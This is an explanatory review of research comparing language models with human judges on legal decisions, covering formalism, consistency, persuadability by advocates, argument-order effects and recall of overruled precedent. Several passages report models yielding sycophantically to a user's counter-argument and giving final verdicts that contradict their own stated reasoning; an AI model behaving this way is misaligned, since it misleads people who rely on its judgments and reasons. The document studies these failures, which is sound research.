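Several simple strategies would produce scores like those at the bottom of the table. A judge who always applies the law of the place of the accident scores 50%, because that is right in every Wyoming case and wrong in every South Dakota case. Always choosing Kansas law also scores 50%, as does tossing a coin, on average. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout may have done any of these things. GPT-4.1 is a later OpenAI model than GPT-4o, so the formalism that Posner and Saran found in GPT-4o did not simply carry over when OpenAI's next models faced a different legal problem.

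Skill at multi-step problems may explain much of the ranking. The four highest-scoring models can all write out a long chain of thought before answering, and the three lowest-scoring models were not built to do so. To decide the case, a model must note which state the court is in, take that state's doctrine, and match it to the place of the accident or the parties' home. A model that gets one step wrong departs from the law, but the error is not evidence of concern for fairness. The trend that Posner and Saran see towards error-free formalism may therefore be partly a trend towards getting multi-step problems right. Seven models from three developers are too few to settle the point, since the models also differ in size, age and training.

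The design also limits what can be inferred from an average score. Wyoming's rule always pointed to the law of the place of the accident, and South Dakota's standard always pointed to the law of the common home. A decision-maker who did better in Wyoming may have found rules more constraining than standards, or may have preferred the law of the place of the accident. Klerman and Spamann acknowledge this problem in their own experiment. It doesn't affect a perfect score, but either explanation could account for a score such as Llama 4 Maverick's 75%.

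### Legal rules against fair results

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with members of the public and with legal professionals, including judges. They ran six experiments using vignettes (short case descriptions) and collected about 50,000 decisions. In each experiment, applying a legal rule was in tension with doing justice in the particular case.

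In an invented example, a statute gives people 30 days to appeal against the loss of a benefit, and a woman files on day 31 because she was in hospital the day before. The rule requires the court to turn her away, though most people would think it fairer to hear her.

Katz and Zamir's human participants balanced the legal rules against justice. The models largely ignored justice, in both their decisions and their reasoning, when instructed to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when instructed to decide on the basis of justice. In the invented case, a model with this tendency would reject the woman's appeal if instructed to follow the law and hear it if instructed to decide on the basis of justice.

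These models disregarded a statute when told to, which a committed formalist would resist, so they seem to follow rules largely because the prompt asks them to. GPT-4o resisted Posner and Saran's sympathy prompt in the war crimes appeal, but this may not count against that explanation. The prompt only asked it to consider an extra factor while still deciding a legal appeal, whereas telling a model to decide by justice replaces the legal standard altogether.

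Katz and Zamir also tested four smaller changes.

The models mostly reached the same decision whether or not they had to give reasons, whereas having to give reasons did affect people's responses. A person who has to justify a decision may abandon one that is hard to defend.

Supplying precedents also had little effect on the models, although it did affect people. In the war crimes appeal, however, GPT-4o followed the precedent closely. The tribunal's statute leaves aiding and abetting undefined, so the precedent supplied a missing rule, whereas the models in Katz and Zamir's experiments already had a rule to apply. This probably explains the different results. If so, a precedent influences a model's answer when it fills a gap in the law. It remains unclear how a model decides when two precedents fill the same gap in opposite ways.

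Prompting the models to consider sympathy for a litigant made them somewhat less formalist, though they remained far more rigid than people. Posner and Saran had found no such effect. The models' decisions may have been harder to change in their case because a general's remorse has no bearing on guilt, while a litigant's hardship is often a legitimate reason to relax a rule. Katz and Zamir also had tens of thousands of decisions, so they could detect smaller changes.

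Asking models to predict what judges would decide had a similar, modest effect. This is some evidence against the theory that training on judges' official reasons leaves models without information about how judges behave. If a model's answer changes when it is asked to predict a ruling instead of making one, it has some information about judges that it does not use when deciding. That information may be as crude as a general expectation that real courts are lenient.

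Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law*, a page on Katz's research, describes a related result in contract law. When a business partner faced genuine hardship, people sometimes waived their rights and even shared the loss. GPT-4o almost never shared a loss, and it justified strict enforcement as both legally and morally correct. This moral justification weakens the suggestion that the model sets morality aside when it handles a legal question.

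The models' decisions also varied far less than people's did. Katz and Zamir call consistency generally a virtue but also discuss its shortcomings. Consistency can be a drawback when a legal question is open. If every federal court had used the same model to interpret "exceeds authorized access", the circuits might never have split, and the Supreme Court would have had fewer developed arguments for the rule it eventually adopted.

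### Testing the inference to "formalist"

"Formalist" can mean following precedent or not being swayed by sympathy. Norton (2025), a US bankruptcy judge writing in the *ABI Journal*, quotes the definition in *Judge AI*, which uses both meanings. The model is more formalist "in the sense of following precedent", and judges are less so "in the sense of being swayed by sympathy". Evidence for one kind of formalism is not evidence for the other, because a judge can be unmoved by sympathy and still get the law wrong, as many did in the accident case, or can follow precedent in most cases and yield to sympathy in a few.

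A verdict of affirm or reverse is also a coarse measure. An unsympathetic defendant might make a model slightly more inclined to convict, but if the precedent already strongly favours conviction, the model will convict a sympathetic defendant too and the experiment will record no effect. "Not affected by sympathy" therefore means that sympathy was too weak to change the decision in this case, though it might still change the decision in a closer one.

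The number of runs can make these findings look more general than they are. The 61 judges had different training and temperaments, so their decisions are some evidence of how federal judges decide as a group, whereas every run of GPT-5 comes from the same system. Ten thousand runs would show very precisely how GPT-5 answers that prompt, but almost nothing about another model, another accident or another wording. The statistical tests that distinguish GPT-5 from the judges are valid for comparing one model with a sample of judges on one case.

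That case has only four legally distinct versions, one for each pairing of court and accident location, because changing which party is sympathetic makes no legal difference. A model that picked a state at random for each version, and then stuck to its choices, would get all four right about one time in 16. Guessing is still an unlikely explanation for GPT-5's score, but the 100% comes from only four closely related questions, however many times the model answered them.

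Some of the answers may have been in the training data. Klerman and Spamann published their experiment in 2022, three years before GPT-5 appeared, and lawyers have written a great deal about accidents involving more than one state. A model could have learned from that material which state's law counts as correct in the experiment. But GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout also came out after the experiment was published and scored no better than chance, so the availability of the material was evidently not enough for a model to answer correctly. A fair test would use an unpublished case, preferably with fictional states whose rules appear only in the prompt.

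The main weakness in the inference is that the accident case poses a different kind of question from *Valle*. Wyoming has one rule for accident cases, and a judge there must apply it. The Eleventh Circuit panel was similarly bound by *Rodriguez*, but the Second Circuit in *Valle* could choose between two rules. "Follow the law" did not determine which rule that court should choose, so GPT-5's perfect record in the accident case does not show what it would have done in *Valle*.

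Models can give very different contract advice when the law leaves a choice. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports an experiment in which five models made 158,388 decisions about whether a party should break a contract to take a more profitable opportunity if it could fully compensate the other side. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 recommended breach 100% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time.

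The models were giving business advice here, not deciding a case, so the result does not show how either would resolve a circuit split. But GPT-5 was as consistent as in the accident case, even though no rule of law requires anyone to break a profitable contract. Its consistency must have come from something else, such as a learned preference for the economic argument. A model that took the same side of a circuit split in every run could also be expressing a preference, and its consistency alone would not show whether it was following the law.

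### Whether the judges' departures were errors or judgment

Whether a model did better or worse than the judges depends on why the judges departed from the law. According to a *Washington Post* column that the law school excerpts in *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, the results point either to judges' fallibility or to their superior wisdom, and these may be the same thing.

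The argument that the judges erred is strongest where the law gave them little discretion, as in Wyoming, where some still did not follow the rule. Overall, the judges' decisions matched the law about as often as a coin toss would have, which makes it hard for people to know their rights before they sue or settle.

The argument for judgment is that strictly applying a rule can produce a bad result, and experienced judges know when to avoid it. According to Computertrends' summary of the argument, judges who seem inconsistent when applying a standard may be deliberately avoiding morally or socially wrong decisions. It quotes Posner and Saran as calling this apparent weakness of human judges a strength. The University of Chicago Law School reports that Posner used the comparison with students to make the same point in an April 2026 lecture, asking, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

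The comparison with students does not show that their closer adherence to precedent is a defect. Students also lack courtroom experience, knowledge of people, and practice in managing a dispute, and any of these could be why nobody wants them as judges. Showing that closer adherence is a defect would require cases in which judges got better results by departing from the law than they would have by following it, and neither experiment measured the quality of results independently of the law.

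The two experiments also support different readings. Departures from the expected result in South Dakota may have been permissible under a flexible standard, and Posner and Saran accept that they need not be lawless. The decisions in the war crimes appeal are harder to defend as wisdom, because the judges treated the two generals differently for the same conduct. A judge who thinks that criminal liability should depend on character can say so in an opinion, which a higher court can review, but none of the judges did.

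*Generative Misinterpretation (2026)*, a law review article, argues that legitimate legal interpretation takes more than putting words on a page, which any human or computer can do. On that view, GPT-5 could apply Wyoming's rule without error and still not have done what a judge does. Posner and Saran suggest that whether a model that follows the law more closely is a better judge may depend less on progress in AI than on old disputes in jurisprudence.

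### What the models' reasons said

In the war crimes appeal, GPT-4o described sympathy as legally irrelevant, and sympathy did not change its decisions. On this point, its stated reasons matched its behaviour better than the judges' did. Katz and Zamir found a similar match when they told models to follow the law, as considerations of justice were largely absent from both the decisions and the reasoning. GPT-5 handled the accident case without inventing material or making logical errors, according to Computertrends.

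None of the three studies tested faithfulness. They compared the model's stated reasons with its decisions, and the two can agree even if the reasons played no part in the decisions. For example, a model trained on thousands of opinions could learn to ignore remorse when deciding guilt and, separately, to write that remorse is irrelevant. Posner raised this concern about AI systems in his lecture, saying that "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions".

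In the war crimes appeal, the verdicts changed when Posner and Saran changed the precedent, so the precedent influenced GPT-4o's decisions, at least on average. The experiment with judges did not detect even an average effect. But the result for GPT-4o doesn't show that the reasons it wrote about the precedent affected its decisions. The briefs argued about whichever case was in the file, and the model may have responded to those arguments, to the holding, or just to the presence of a case that favoured one side. The accident case has the same limitation. GPT-5's answer changed with the governing doctrine, as it should have, but the experiment did not alter GPT-5's written reasoning to see whether the answer depended on it.

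Katz and Zamir found that asking a model for reasons barely changes its decision, which has two possible explanations. The model may reach its answer first and then write a justification for it. Or the written reasoning may produce the answer, but the same one the model would have given without it, because the rule in the vignette was clear. Clear cases are therefore poor tests of which explanation is right. A model generates text in sequence, so reasons written after the verdict cannot have influenced it.

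## Tests on real appeals that divided the judges

The accident case had a legally correct answer, at least on its designers' reading of the law, and GPT-5 gave it every time. Many real appeals have no answer that all competent lawyers would accept. When a judge dissents, judges with similar training have read the same briefs and precedents and reached opposite results. Researchers can give such a case to a model without treating either result as correct, and measure how consistent the model's answers are, what changes them, and whether they favor one side.

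### Asking the same question again

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme built a dataset of divided decisions from the US federal courts of appeals. Suttle and Lillis (2026) reused part of it in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, which describes the procedure. OpenAI's o1 model receives every opinion in a case, majority and dissent, and condenses them into three paragraphs of facts and two of legal argument. The model being tested then reads the summary and picks the party that should win.

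One of the 500 questions comes from *Lanphere & Urbaniak v. Colorado*, a 1994 Tenth Circuit case. Colorado had stopped releasing the names and addresses of people charged with certain offences if the requester wanted to solicit their business. Two law partners and the director of a recovery programme, who had been using the records to send advertising, argued that the restriction was unconstitutional. The state relied on *Houchins v. KQED*, in which the Supreme Court had found no general constitutional right to government information. The challengers relied on *Press-Enterprise* and *Globe Newspaper*, in which the Court had recognized a right of access to criminal proceedings. All three decisions bound the Tenth Circuit, so its judges had to decide which line of cases covered these records.

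GPT-4o gave its more common answer to this question in 60% of runs, Claude 3.5 in 55% and Gemini 1.5 in 50%. All three models were unusually inconsistent on this question, but they also gave inconsistent answers to others in the dataset, even at a temperature of 0. Temperature controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. At 0, a model should in principle always produce the same text. In practice, small differences in how a provider's servers carry out the calculation can change one word, and everything after it may then differ.

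Those models date from 2024, and newer ones appear steadier. Suttle and Lillis repeatedly gave later models the facts of a divided case and the legal question, without any arguments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time, GPT-5.1 93% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 92%. Some small models were much less consistent, including Magistral Small at 71% and GPT-5-nano, on its lowest reasoning setting, at 72%. The cases and prompts differed from those in the earlier test, so the figures do not measure the improvement exactly.

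Small changes of wording can also change an answer. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 138 insurance disputes and asked about each in nine ways. In one example, modelled on a real case, a contractor insured for "landscaping" installs a trampoline in a family's garden. A model might be asked whether he is covered, "yes or no", or the same question with "no or yes", or whether it disagrees that he is covered. The researchers found that such changes could lead to "wildly different conclusions", and they warn that a party with an interest in the outcome could exploit this. This already matters in practice because the federal judge Kevin Newsom has put questions about ordinary meaning to chatbots and discussed the replies in two opinions.

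Several of the nine versions contain a negative. Language models often make errors with negatives, so some of the inconsistency may come from those errors rather than from different legal judgments. In addition, the disputes depended on the ordinary meaning of a word, with no precedent on either side.

### Measuring how much the advocate matters

In a real appeal, judges also hear argument. Suttle and Lillis start from the idea that a judge must be open to changing their mind to give the parties a hearing, but must still decide the case rather than always follow the more skilful advocate. Their experiment measures a model's "persuadability", meaning how far its verdict depends on who wrote the arguments.

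They used 15 divided decisions. Five were chosen at random from the US dataset, five were the most recent from the Court of Appeal of England and Wales before October 2025, and five were the most recent from the Irish Supreme Court.

GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro acted as advocates. For each side of each case, each model wrote five arguments of up to 300 words from only the facts and the legal question, then five more with a summary of the arguments from the real case added. Each model wrote 300 arguments, for a total of 1,200.

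In each trial, a judge model read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by different advocates. It then reasoned step by step and named a winner. Suttle and Lillis tested 20 judge set-ups, some of which used the same model with different amounts of reasoning, and collected about 24,000 decisions. They assigned advocates to sides at random, so no advocate should have had the better side more often than another. If the arguments had no effect on a judge model's decisions, each advocate would therefore win about half the time.

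Pairwise persuadability measures the departure from that even split:

|m1 − m2| / 2n

Here m1 and m2 are the numbers of wins for the two advocates, and n is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials and the other wins 25, the score is 50/200, or 0.25. The score ranges from 0, when the advocates win equally often, to 0.5, when one always wins. Adding 0.5 to the score gives the stronger advocate's win rate. Population persuadability is the average score over all six pairings of the four advocates.

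Chance alone produces a score above 0, because the formula counts a lead for either advocate. With about 100 trials per pairing, a judge model unaffected by the advocates would still average about 0.04. Scores near the bottom of the observed range are therefore weaker evidence of persuadability than they appear, although Suttle and Lillis found a statistically significant effect for every judge model.

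Population persuadability ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 70% of trials. In the most lopsided pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of trials, depending on the judge model. The table shows eight of the 20 set-ups. The first two columns of figures come from trials in which the advocates had not seen the real arguments.

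| Judge model | Population persuadability | Stronger advocate's win rate, most lopsided pairing | Verdict changed when the order was reversed | Verdict changed after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 0.10 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 0.11 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, more reasoning* | 0.11 | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 0.19 | 90% | 16% | 76% |
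| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 0.20 | 82% | 26% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reasoning on | 0.20 | 85% | 27% | 82% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.12 | 72% | 35% | 75% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 0.09 | 63% | 58% | 82% |

*Gemini 3.1 Pro in the last two columns, because Google had withdrawn the earlier version.

More reasoning made little difference to persuadability. Among the large commercial models, the higher reasoning setting lowered persuadability in five of six comparisons, but by only 0.01 or 0.02, and both settings used some reasoning. Several smaller and open models were more persuadable with more reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, for example, scored 0.20 with reasoning on and 0.15 with it off. The only statistically significant difference across all the models was for GPT-5-nano, which was also more persuadable with more reasoning.

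### Two ways of being hard to persuade

GPT-5-nano on minimal reasoning had the lowest population persuadability of all. A low score can mean either that a judge decides at random after reading the two briefs or that it studies the facts and reaches a conclusion that argument cannot change. Suttle and Lillis acknowledge that their measure cannot tell these apart, so they ran further tests.

In one test, each judge model first decided a case from the facts and the legal question. It then received the same material with a single argument, written by GPT-5.1, for the side it had rejected, and no reminder of its earlier answer. GPT-5-nano switched sides 82% of the time, while GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely did. The large commercial models were hard to persuade in both tests, which is consistent with their having a view of the case. The small model usually followed an argument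 when it saw only one. When it saw two competing arguments, it apparently could not tell which was better, and its verdicts split almost evenly.

The large models' independence also depended on how the conversation was set up. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict 55% of the time when the conversation included its earlier answer followed by a user's argument for the other side, compared with 11% when it included only the argument. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user. Having two opposing advocates largely removes the problem because there is no single user position to agree with. GPT-5.1, by contrast, changed its verdict less often when the conversation included its earlier answer.

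A further test reversed the order of the parties and their arguments in every trial between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. The verdict changed in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the set-up. Of the 20 set-ups, three significantly favoured the first party and five the second. GPT-5-nano on minimal reasoning had no significant preference overall but changed its verdict in 58% of trials, close to the 50% expected from random verdicts.

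Suttle and Lillis conclude that the order of the arguments affected verdicts beyond the models' ordinary instability, because reversing the order changed verdicts more often than models departed from their usual answers when given no arguments. That comparison somewhat overstates the effect of order, because two runs disagree whenever exactly one of them departs from the usual answer. A model that gives its usual answer 92% of the time can therefore disagree with itself in up to 15% of pairs of identical runs (2 × 0.92 × 0.08). Gemini 3.1 Pro was that consistent and changed its verdict in only 11% of reversed trials, so order may not have affected it at all. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same calculation gives at most 6%, but the model changed its verdict in 18% of reversed trials. Order very probably did affect its verdicts, unless being given arguments makes the model less consistent.

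### Whether law or rhetoric did the persuading

The stronger advocate, GPT-5.1, may win because it raises a legal point that GPT-4o missed, in which case a judge who follows it may reach a better decision. It may also win by making the same point as GPT-4o in better prose, which gives the judge no new information about the case.

Suttle and Lillis had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argue against a copy of itself. One copy had the real lawyers' arguments, while the other had only the facts and the legal question. The better-informed copy won more often in all eight match-ups, but usually by a small margin, with win rates from 51% to 68%. GPT-4o, the weaker advocate, gained more from the extra material, which suggests that it had been missing legal points. Only one of the eight results was statistically significant on its own. Together they are stronger evidence, but they are not fully independent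 because they involve only two advocates and four judge models.

Persuadability was higher for the US cases than for the Irish ones in 34 of 40 comparisons, and the variation between countries was significant in 13 of the 40. The US cases should score higher if legal content helps persuade the judge models, because models have probably seen much more American law than Irish law, and a model that knows the law should be better able to recognize a strong legal argument. But there were only five cases from each country, and a good advocate may have had less chance to make a difference in the Irish ones.

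Human readers only partly agreed with the judge models. Two law graduates read 180 pairs of arguments for the same side of the same case and picked the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed with each other on only 100 pairs, little better than chance. Both rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate, as the judge models did, but neither rated GPT-4o the worst, although the judge models consistently found it the least persuasive. The models may therefore respond to features of an argument that lawyers do not value. However, two graduates who disagreed so often are a weak standard of comparison, and no practising judges read the arguments.

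Suttle and Lillis used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the models' arguments as resting on a statute's text, its purpose, the wider legal system, or precedent. Precedent was the main argument in a surprisingly small share, 5% to 8%, of what GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote. These labels are rough, since Claude matched the human classification only half the time for the main argument and 70% of the time for the opening argument.

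Across all the judge models, a submission that opened with precedent had about 25% better odds of winning than one that opened with the text. But opening with precedent roughly halved the odds with Gemini 3 Pro as judge, and cut them by about a third with GPT-5.1 on medium reasoning. Suttle and Lillis caution against reading this as advice to advocates, because an advocate can lead with a strong precedent only when one exists. The pattern may reflect which cases had such a precedent, and it does not show that the models gave precedent more or less weight than other arguments.

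### Which side the models take

The large commercial models clearly preferred one party in 11 to 13 of the 15 cases, regardless of who argued them. Their preferences matched the real outcome only about half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, clearly preferred one party in 13 cases, and that party had won in court in six of them. Disagreeing with the outcome of a hard case doesn't count against a model, because the dissenting judges disagreed with it too.

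That reading holds only if the real winner always appeared as the first party. Suttle and Lillis state in one place that it did, but in another that they randomized the order of the arguments. If the first party was not always the winner, the figures do not measure agreement with the courts.

On famous cases, models side with the court far more often. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, gave ten recent models the facts and the central question of 110 US Supreme Court cases, each with one majority opinion and one dissent. The models' answers matched the majority's in 91% of cases on average, ranging from 77% for Qwen3.7-Flash to 97% for Claude Opus 5. Always giving the more common answer, yes or no, would have scored 57%. Zheng and colleagues attribute the high figure mostly to recall, which is plausible because the Court decided the cases between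 2005 and 2025 and each attracted wide coverage. The models may therefore have remembered many of the rulings rather than chosen between the majority's position and the dissent's.

They then asked the models to predict how an unnamed justice would answer, given a profile of that justice's legal philosophy compiled from earlier opinions. Accuracy rose from 9% to 41% for justices who had dissented, and fell from 91% to 83% for those in the majority. The models could therefore use a profile to predict a dissent, but their answers still seem to have been biased towards the Court's actual ruling. The profiles covered fourteen dimensions, including textualism versus purpose and restraint versus activism. Thirteen of these improved the predictions when supplied alone, while the judge's attitude to precedent made them slightly worse.

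Models can also converge on one side of a disagreement when there is no published ruling they could have memorized. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers to Thai bar exam questions. The examiners split between two coherent readings where the grading rules left the standard for good reasoning open. Twenty-two of the models gave marks in or near the range of the majority reading, and only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to the minority one. Grading an exam differs greatly from deciding an appeal, but the result suggests that agreement among many models should not be counted as many independent opinions, since the models may share a leaning that a third or half of the profession would reject.

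Such leanings may come from the balance of opinion in the training data. Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, asked eight older models about 32 politically charged Supreme Court cases, using the wording of a public opinion survey. One question was whether states could ban in-person religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic. In the survey, 77% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats supported the Court's decision that they could not.

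Xu and colleagues also searched five large collections of training text for documents about each case and had Llama 3 70B score how far each document supported the ruling. The answers of two OLMo models correlated with the scores for their own training collection at 0.63 and 0.57, where 1 would be a perfect match. Most of the models' answers showed no significant correlation with the views of the surveyed public, but Llama 3 70B's correlated with Democrats' views at 0.48. Its answers correlated with a stand-in for its training data at 0.53, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

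These are correlations, so they do not prove that the documents caused the answers. Llama 3 70B scored the documents and was also one of the models tested, although its scores agreed reasonably well with human scores on a sample of 80. The models were also giving opinions on a policy question, with no precedents to weigh. Still, if the same mechanism works in legal disputes, a model could favour the side of a circuit split that has received more favourable coverage.

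Different models can also give opposite advice on the same legal facts. In the contract experiment, GPT-5 always recommended a profitable breach and Claude Opus 4.1 almost never did. The experiment comes from a working paper by Filevine, a company that sells legal software. In a summary published by Vanderbilt Law School, John Rizner of Filevine reports that every model correctly calculated the price at which breach became profitable, so the models differed on whether to act on that calculation.

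Telling models to act as the client's attorney raised Claude Opus 4.1's rate of recommending breach by 24 points, lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 21, and left GPT-5's at 100%. Telling them to "decide as a judge" could have equally unpredictable effects, though the Filevine study did not test this. Rizner recommends that lawyers check high-stakes advice with several models, which would reveal any disagreement between them but not resolve it.

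### When the verdict contradicts the reasons

None of these experiments were designed to test whether stated reasons are faithful, but Suttle and Lillis noticed some that plainly were not. Their judge models had to reason step by step and then name the winner on the last line. Occasionally the reasoning favored one party and the last line named the other. The researchers counted the last line as the verdict and did not measure how often this happened, since that would have meant checking all 24,000 decisions.

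Instability is more ambiguous evidence. Suppose a model finds for Colorado in one run, citing *Houchins*, and for the law partners in the next, citing *Press-Enterprise*. It may have picked each result by chance and then written reasons to fit. Or chance may have affected an early sentence of the reasoning, such as one that describes the case as being about access to information, and the rest of the argument may then have led to the verdict. The second process is faithful in Barez and colleagues' causal sense, because the reasoning produced the answer. It is still a poor way to decide a case, because the choice between two lines of authority depended on chance wording.

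When reversing the order of the briefs changes the winner, the order helped cause the verdict, and an opinion that discusses only the merits is incomplete. The same is true when the advocate's style determines the result. Suttle and Lillis did not analyse the judge models' written reasons, so it is unknown whether any of them mentioned order or style.

### From a dissent to a circuit split

Judges can disagree even when precedents don't conflict, and the advocates' heavy reliance on text and purpose suggests that many of the 15 disputes were of this kind. The *Lanphere* question comes closer to a conflict of precedent, because each side had Supreme Court decisions to cite. But that dispute was over how far two lines of binding authority reached, whereas in a circuit split neither side's rulings bind a court whose own circuit has not ruled.

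Precedents can also conflict without any dissent, as when two circuits split although each panel is unanimous. A dataset selected for dissents would omit these conflicts.

Suttle and Lillis's prompts also left out which court was deciding and when, asking only how "a US court" should decide. When courts are split, those details determine whether a court must follow one side or may choose. Without them, a model's verdict can't show whether it follows binding authority or how it chooses when it is free to.

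*Hallucination-Free?* (2024), an evaluation of commercial AI legal research tools, is the only test here that uses real circuit splits, but its questions on them measure whether a tool knows which authority controls, not how it would resolve the conflict. It includes ten questions drawn from Bloomberg Law articles on current splits. One is whether prosecutors in the Sixth Circuit must prove that a person accused of harbouring undocumented immigrants acted intentionally. The correct answer is whatever rule the Sixth Circuit has adopted, even if another circuit has the better argument, so a tool could answer all ten questions correctly without ever choosing a side.

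In none of these studies did researchers give a model both sides of an open split and ask which it should adopt, and it is unclear whether anyone has. Researchers would need to tell the model that it is deciding for a named circuit that has not ruled on the question, and give it the leading opinions from each side. They would then repeat the question many times, changing the order of the opinions and the circuit named as the source of each. They would also need a split that was still open when the model's training ended, because otherwise the model might repeat the Supreme Court's answer, as it could with Van Buren's case.

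## Tests of whether models know which authority controls

Before a model can choose a side in a split, it has to establish that there is one. Many apparent conflicts are not real, because one of the cases has been overruled, is only persuasive or can be distinguished. In English law, a decision may also lose its binding force if it is *per incuriam*, meaning that the court disregarded a precedent it had no power to disregard. Di Florio and colleagues include this exception in their formal account of binding precedent.

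Researchers have tested parts of this sorting separately. None of these tests has a model decide an appeal, only one includes real conflicts between authorities, and all of them score the model's answer, not how much its stated reasons influenced it. But they help separate two kinds of failure. A model may not know the law, for instance that *Rodriguez* lost its force in June 2021, and supplying the law fixes this. Or it may fail to apply the relevant text and the rule of priority even when both are in its prompt.

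### Answering from memory

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, tested what GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 could recall about US federal cases without giving them any documents. The questions ranged from who wrote an opinion to the year the Supreme Court overruled a case. On questions that the researchers could check against records, the share of false answers ranged from 58% (GPT-4) to 88% (Llama 2).

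One task comes close to testing whether models can tell that two precedents conflict. The models received the names and citations of two cases and had to state whether the cases agreed. Of the 5,000 pairs, 2,839 agreed and 2,161 disagreed. The models were wrong about half the time, while always answering "agree" would have been wrong 43% of the time. They did better on newer and more prominent cases, which is consistent with their errors coming from not knowing the cases.

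Newer models have long since replaced all four, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can recall. The test is still a useful example of one that measures only knowledge. A model that fails it might still handle the same two cases well if given both opinions.

### Finding the overruled case in the opinion that overruled it

Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, collected 236 instances in which a majority of the US Supreme Court explicitly overruled earlier authority. They put the full text of the overruling opinion in the prompt, so models did not have to rely on memory. The median opinion file, including any concurrences and dissents, was about 17,600 words long.

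The researchers asked three questions about each pair. They first asked an open question, which case or cases the opinion had overruled, and a model scored only if it named all of them. They then named both cases and asked whether the later one had overruled the earlier one. The model could answer "true", "false" or "unknown", and the correct answer was always "true". Finally, they reversed the cases, which made the correct answer always "false", because an earlier decision cannot overrule a later one.

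| Model | Named every overruled case | Confirmed the overruling | Rejected the reversed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% | 63% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 1% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 12% | 92% |

Zhang and colleagues describe three kinds of error on the open-ended question. Models sometimes named only one of several overruled cases. For example, *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) overruled both *Booth* and *Gathers*, but one response named only *Gathers*. Models also named a case that the opinion mentioned but did not overrule, or one that did not appear in it at all. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite named a case from 1925 when asked what a 1914 decision had overruled.

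The perfect scores on the reversed question are weak evidence of legal understanding, since a model can answer it by comparing two dates. The second question is more revealing. GPT-5 answered "false" for 55 of the 236 overrulings, even though the opinion in its prompt announced each one. Gemini 2.5 Pro made that mistake only five times but answered "unknown" 131 times. Poor reading can't fully explain the "unknown" answers, because Gemini had correctly named the overruled case in at least 73 of the pairs it then failed to confirm. An answer of "unknown" prompts a lawyer to check, while a false denial makes an overruled case look like good law.

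Zhang and colleagues also conclude that all the models did worse on older cases. The evidence is good for GPT-5, whose accuracy on the open question fell from 82% for overrulings since 1954 to 35% for those before 1882. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell only from 75% to 65%, which could easily be chance, since the earliest period has just 17 pairs. The researchers attribute the decline to archaic language and training on modern legal text. Modern overrulings are also more widely discussed, so some correct answers may have come from memory instead of the supplied opinion, though wrong answers still show a failure to use that text.

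All five models date from mid-2025 and their developers have since released stronger ones, so the scores are probably a poor guide to current systems. The test was also legally easy because it left out precedents that the Court had undermined without overruling, which are the ones the circuits disagree about.

### Reporting conflicts that are not there

Later courts can treat a precedent in many ways short of overruling it. Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested whether models could tell these treatments apart in *Validate Your Authority*. They used 239 real citations that commercial services had flagged as negative and a legal expert had then checked. Each model read the later court's passage on the earlier case and sorted the treatment into one of five classes: invalidated, criticised, limited or distinguished, conflict noted, or neutral. Some citations had more than one acceptable answer.

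Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with 79% correct. Since "limited or distinguished" was an acceptable answer for 156 of the citations, a model that always gave it would have scored 65%. With a finer set of 16 labels, GPT-5-mini did best, with 68%. Newer versions have replaced both models.

The "conflict noted" class covers passages in which the later court recorded that authorities disagree. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 12 of the 16 citations in this class. But it applied the label 34 times, and 22 of those did not match the expert's labels, giving a precision of only 0.353. The model also missed nine of the 30 invalidated precedents.

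This is the most direct evidence that a model can report a conflict where there is none, though some of the 22 errors may be mild. A court that disagrees with another court's ruling creates a conflict even if the proper label is "criticised", and Demir and Canbaz do not break down the mistakes. When few citations involve a conflict, even a modest rate of false alarms among the rest can produce more false reports than correct ones. Conflicts would be rarer still in a general legal database than in this collection of troubled precedents, so the same error rate would make a larger share of the reported conflicts false.

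### When the supplied law is false

Putting a law in the prompt helps only if that law governs the question. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the law in the prompt does not govern. The test used 1,127 multiple-choice questions, written by a language model, about pairs of European Union legal acts in which one act affects the other, for instance by repealing it or extending its validity. The questions involve legislation and no precedents, but the task of working out which text is in force is similar.

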